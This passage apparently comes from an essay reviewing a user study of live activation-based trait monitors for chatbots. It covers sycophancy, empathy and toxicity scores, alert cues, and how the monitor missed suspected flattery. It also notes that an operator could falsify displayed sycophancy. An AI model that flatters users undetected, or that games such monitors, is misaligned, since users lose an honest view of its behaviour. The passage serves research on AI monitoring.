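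The same doubt arises for sycophancy. Participant P234 talked to the assistant that had been told to obey its user, and rated it mildly sycophantic, at +0.5. The monitor scored it at −0.74 or lower, far towards the honest end, on ten of 13 turns. By the study's measure, P234 was among the least accurate participants. But it is reasonable to suspect some sycophancy in a chatbot told to obey, and if P234 was right, the monitor missed it and an alert using these scores would not have warned the user.

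The published results can't settle either case, because no independent person rated the replies. The three people who checked the researchers' materials rated system prompts. Blind ratings of the conversations would help. Another group could see scores from someone else's conversation, to test whether an accurate display does better than an irrelevant one.

Karny and colleagues might object to using ratings of the text as the standard, since they argue that activations reveal dispositions the text conceals. If they do, the scores should predict how the chatbot behaves later. A low empathy score for a chatbot that now writes kind replies is useful if the chatbot turns cold when the user becomes upset, but of little interest to the user if it never does.

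### The sycophancy score and the per-turn cue

Before the experiment, Karny and colleagues checked whether the scores responded to what users wrote. They had another model write messages meant to bring out each trait or its opposite, and measured the average change in score after each message.

| Trait and its opposite | Assistant: trait sought | Assistant: opposite sought | Role-play: trait sought | Role-play: opposite sought |
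|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic, unempathetic | +0.66 | −0.12 | +0.69 | −0.06 |
| Robotic, human-like | +0.46 | −0.45 | +0.60 | −0.40 |
| Sophisticated, simplistic | +0.39 | −0.22 | +0.34 | −0.24 |
| Romantic, platonic | +0.37 | −0.01 | +0.29 | −0.10 |
| Toxic, respectful | +0.24 | −0.28 | +0.26 | −0.27 |
| Sycophantic, honest | +0.06 | −0.23 | +0.14 | −0.14 |

Every score moved in the intended direction, which the researchers take as validation. But an alert needs a change large enough to cross a threshold, and messages designed to draw out sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. If the score started at −0.74, the monitor would still rate the chatbot as very honest.

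The assistant may have refused to flatter, in which case the small change in its score was correct. The messages may also have done little to invite flattery, or the last token of the user's message may come too early to show how the model will respond. The check can't distinguish between these explanations because it measured scores without testing whether the replies were sycophantic. Messages seeking honesty moved the assistant's score almost four times as far as those inviting flattery. A user who asks for a brutally honest opinion might therefore lower the reading before the model has given one.

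The study included something like an alert. After each turn, the updating display picked the trait whose score had changed most since the previous turn and placed a line such as "Behavioral Swing: Empathetic" in the chat, with pulsing outlines around the message and the matching parts of the charts. Because it had no danger threshold, it would flag a tiny change in a calm conversation if the other traits had changed even less. It would never flag sycophancy in a chatbot that flattered the user equally on every turn, and it would usually miss a rise of 0.06 because some harmless trait had changed more.

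A 13-turn conversation would contain about a dozen of these cues in ten minutes, whether or not anything was wrong. Because the cue always appeared, the experiment couldn't test what people do when an alert appears or what they assume when it doesn't. If an everyday chatbot showed the cue this often, users would also be likely to pay less attention to it over time.

### The case for continuous displays

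Karny and colleagues argue that harmful behaviour often builds up gradually, with no single reply that stands out, and that people learn how a system works by seeing how it responds to what they do. They were therefore trying to solve a different problem from the one a triggered alert addresses. A user who writes "I have been feeling lonely recently" and sees the romantic score rise learns something about how such messages affect the model. One participant, P229, used the display this way, watching which questions moved the scores most.

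A continuous display needs no threshold, so a tiny rise in a score can't trigger a warning. It can also correct an outdated snapshot, as it did for the participant who found the chatbot uncaring while the static chart still showed slight empathy. But that participant noticed the change by reading the replies, so the case is better evidence that static charts become outdated than that people need charts that update.

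The main drawback of these displays is that users have to keep watching them. Karny and colleagues paid participants, told them to watch how the chatbot's personality changed, and gave them no other task. Under those conditions, people checked the updating display more often than the static one, but found it less clear. Someone who wants help with a difficult email has little reason to study six traits after every message. A chart in a side panel could go unnoticed, as the icon did in the trial with neurologists. A triggered alert would at least reach users who had stopped checking the display.

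Either design depends on an honest operator. The researchers warn that a company could quietly lower the displayed sycophancy to make its product look safer. Users tend to prefer flattering chatbots, so a company could have a commercial reason to do this, and few users would be able to tell.

### Later studies and untested conditions

By early December 2026, there seems to have been no further user trial of a trait display. Two recent studies gave people access to a model's internals for other purposes. In *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), 61 non-experts explored how a model arrives at its next word, using either the study's new tool or an established teaching aid. The comparison of what they learned was inconclusive. In *DimSteer* (2026), 16 people revised drafts using sliders that changed a model's activations, and compared this with giving written instructions. Neither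 study tested warnings or whether people relied on a model's answers appropriately.

Lincroft and colleagues note that most evidence on how people interpret such tools comes from older methods, such as highlighting the parts of an input that influenced a prediction. Those explanations made trust better calibrated in some studies and inflated it in others, and even machine learning practitioners trusted the tools too much. A trait display might do no better, even though its readings come from activations.

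None of the trials of trait displays deliberately tested false readings. The closest comparison is Kamei and colleagues' test of reversed highlights, in which accuracy was lower even though they had told participants that a highlight was only a cue. The displays also had little time to affect people. Two ten-minute conversations can't show whether users would still look at a chart after a month, which is about how long Allan Brooks's delusion lasted. Neither MIT study gave participants a decision to make, so neither could test whether a display helps people reject bad advice.

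Some of this work could start with existing data. Karny and colleagues logged a score after every user message in all 492 conversations, including those where the participant saw no display, and have published their data. If the data include transcripts, reviewers could label the sycophantic replies without seeing the scores, then count how many a given threshold would have caught and how many false banners each participant would have seen.
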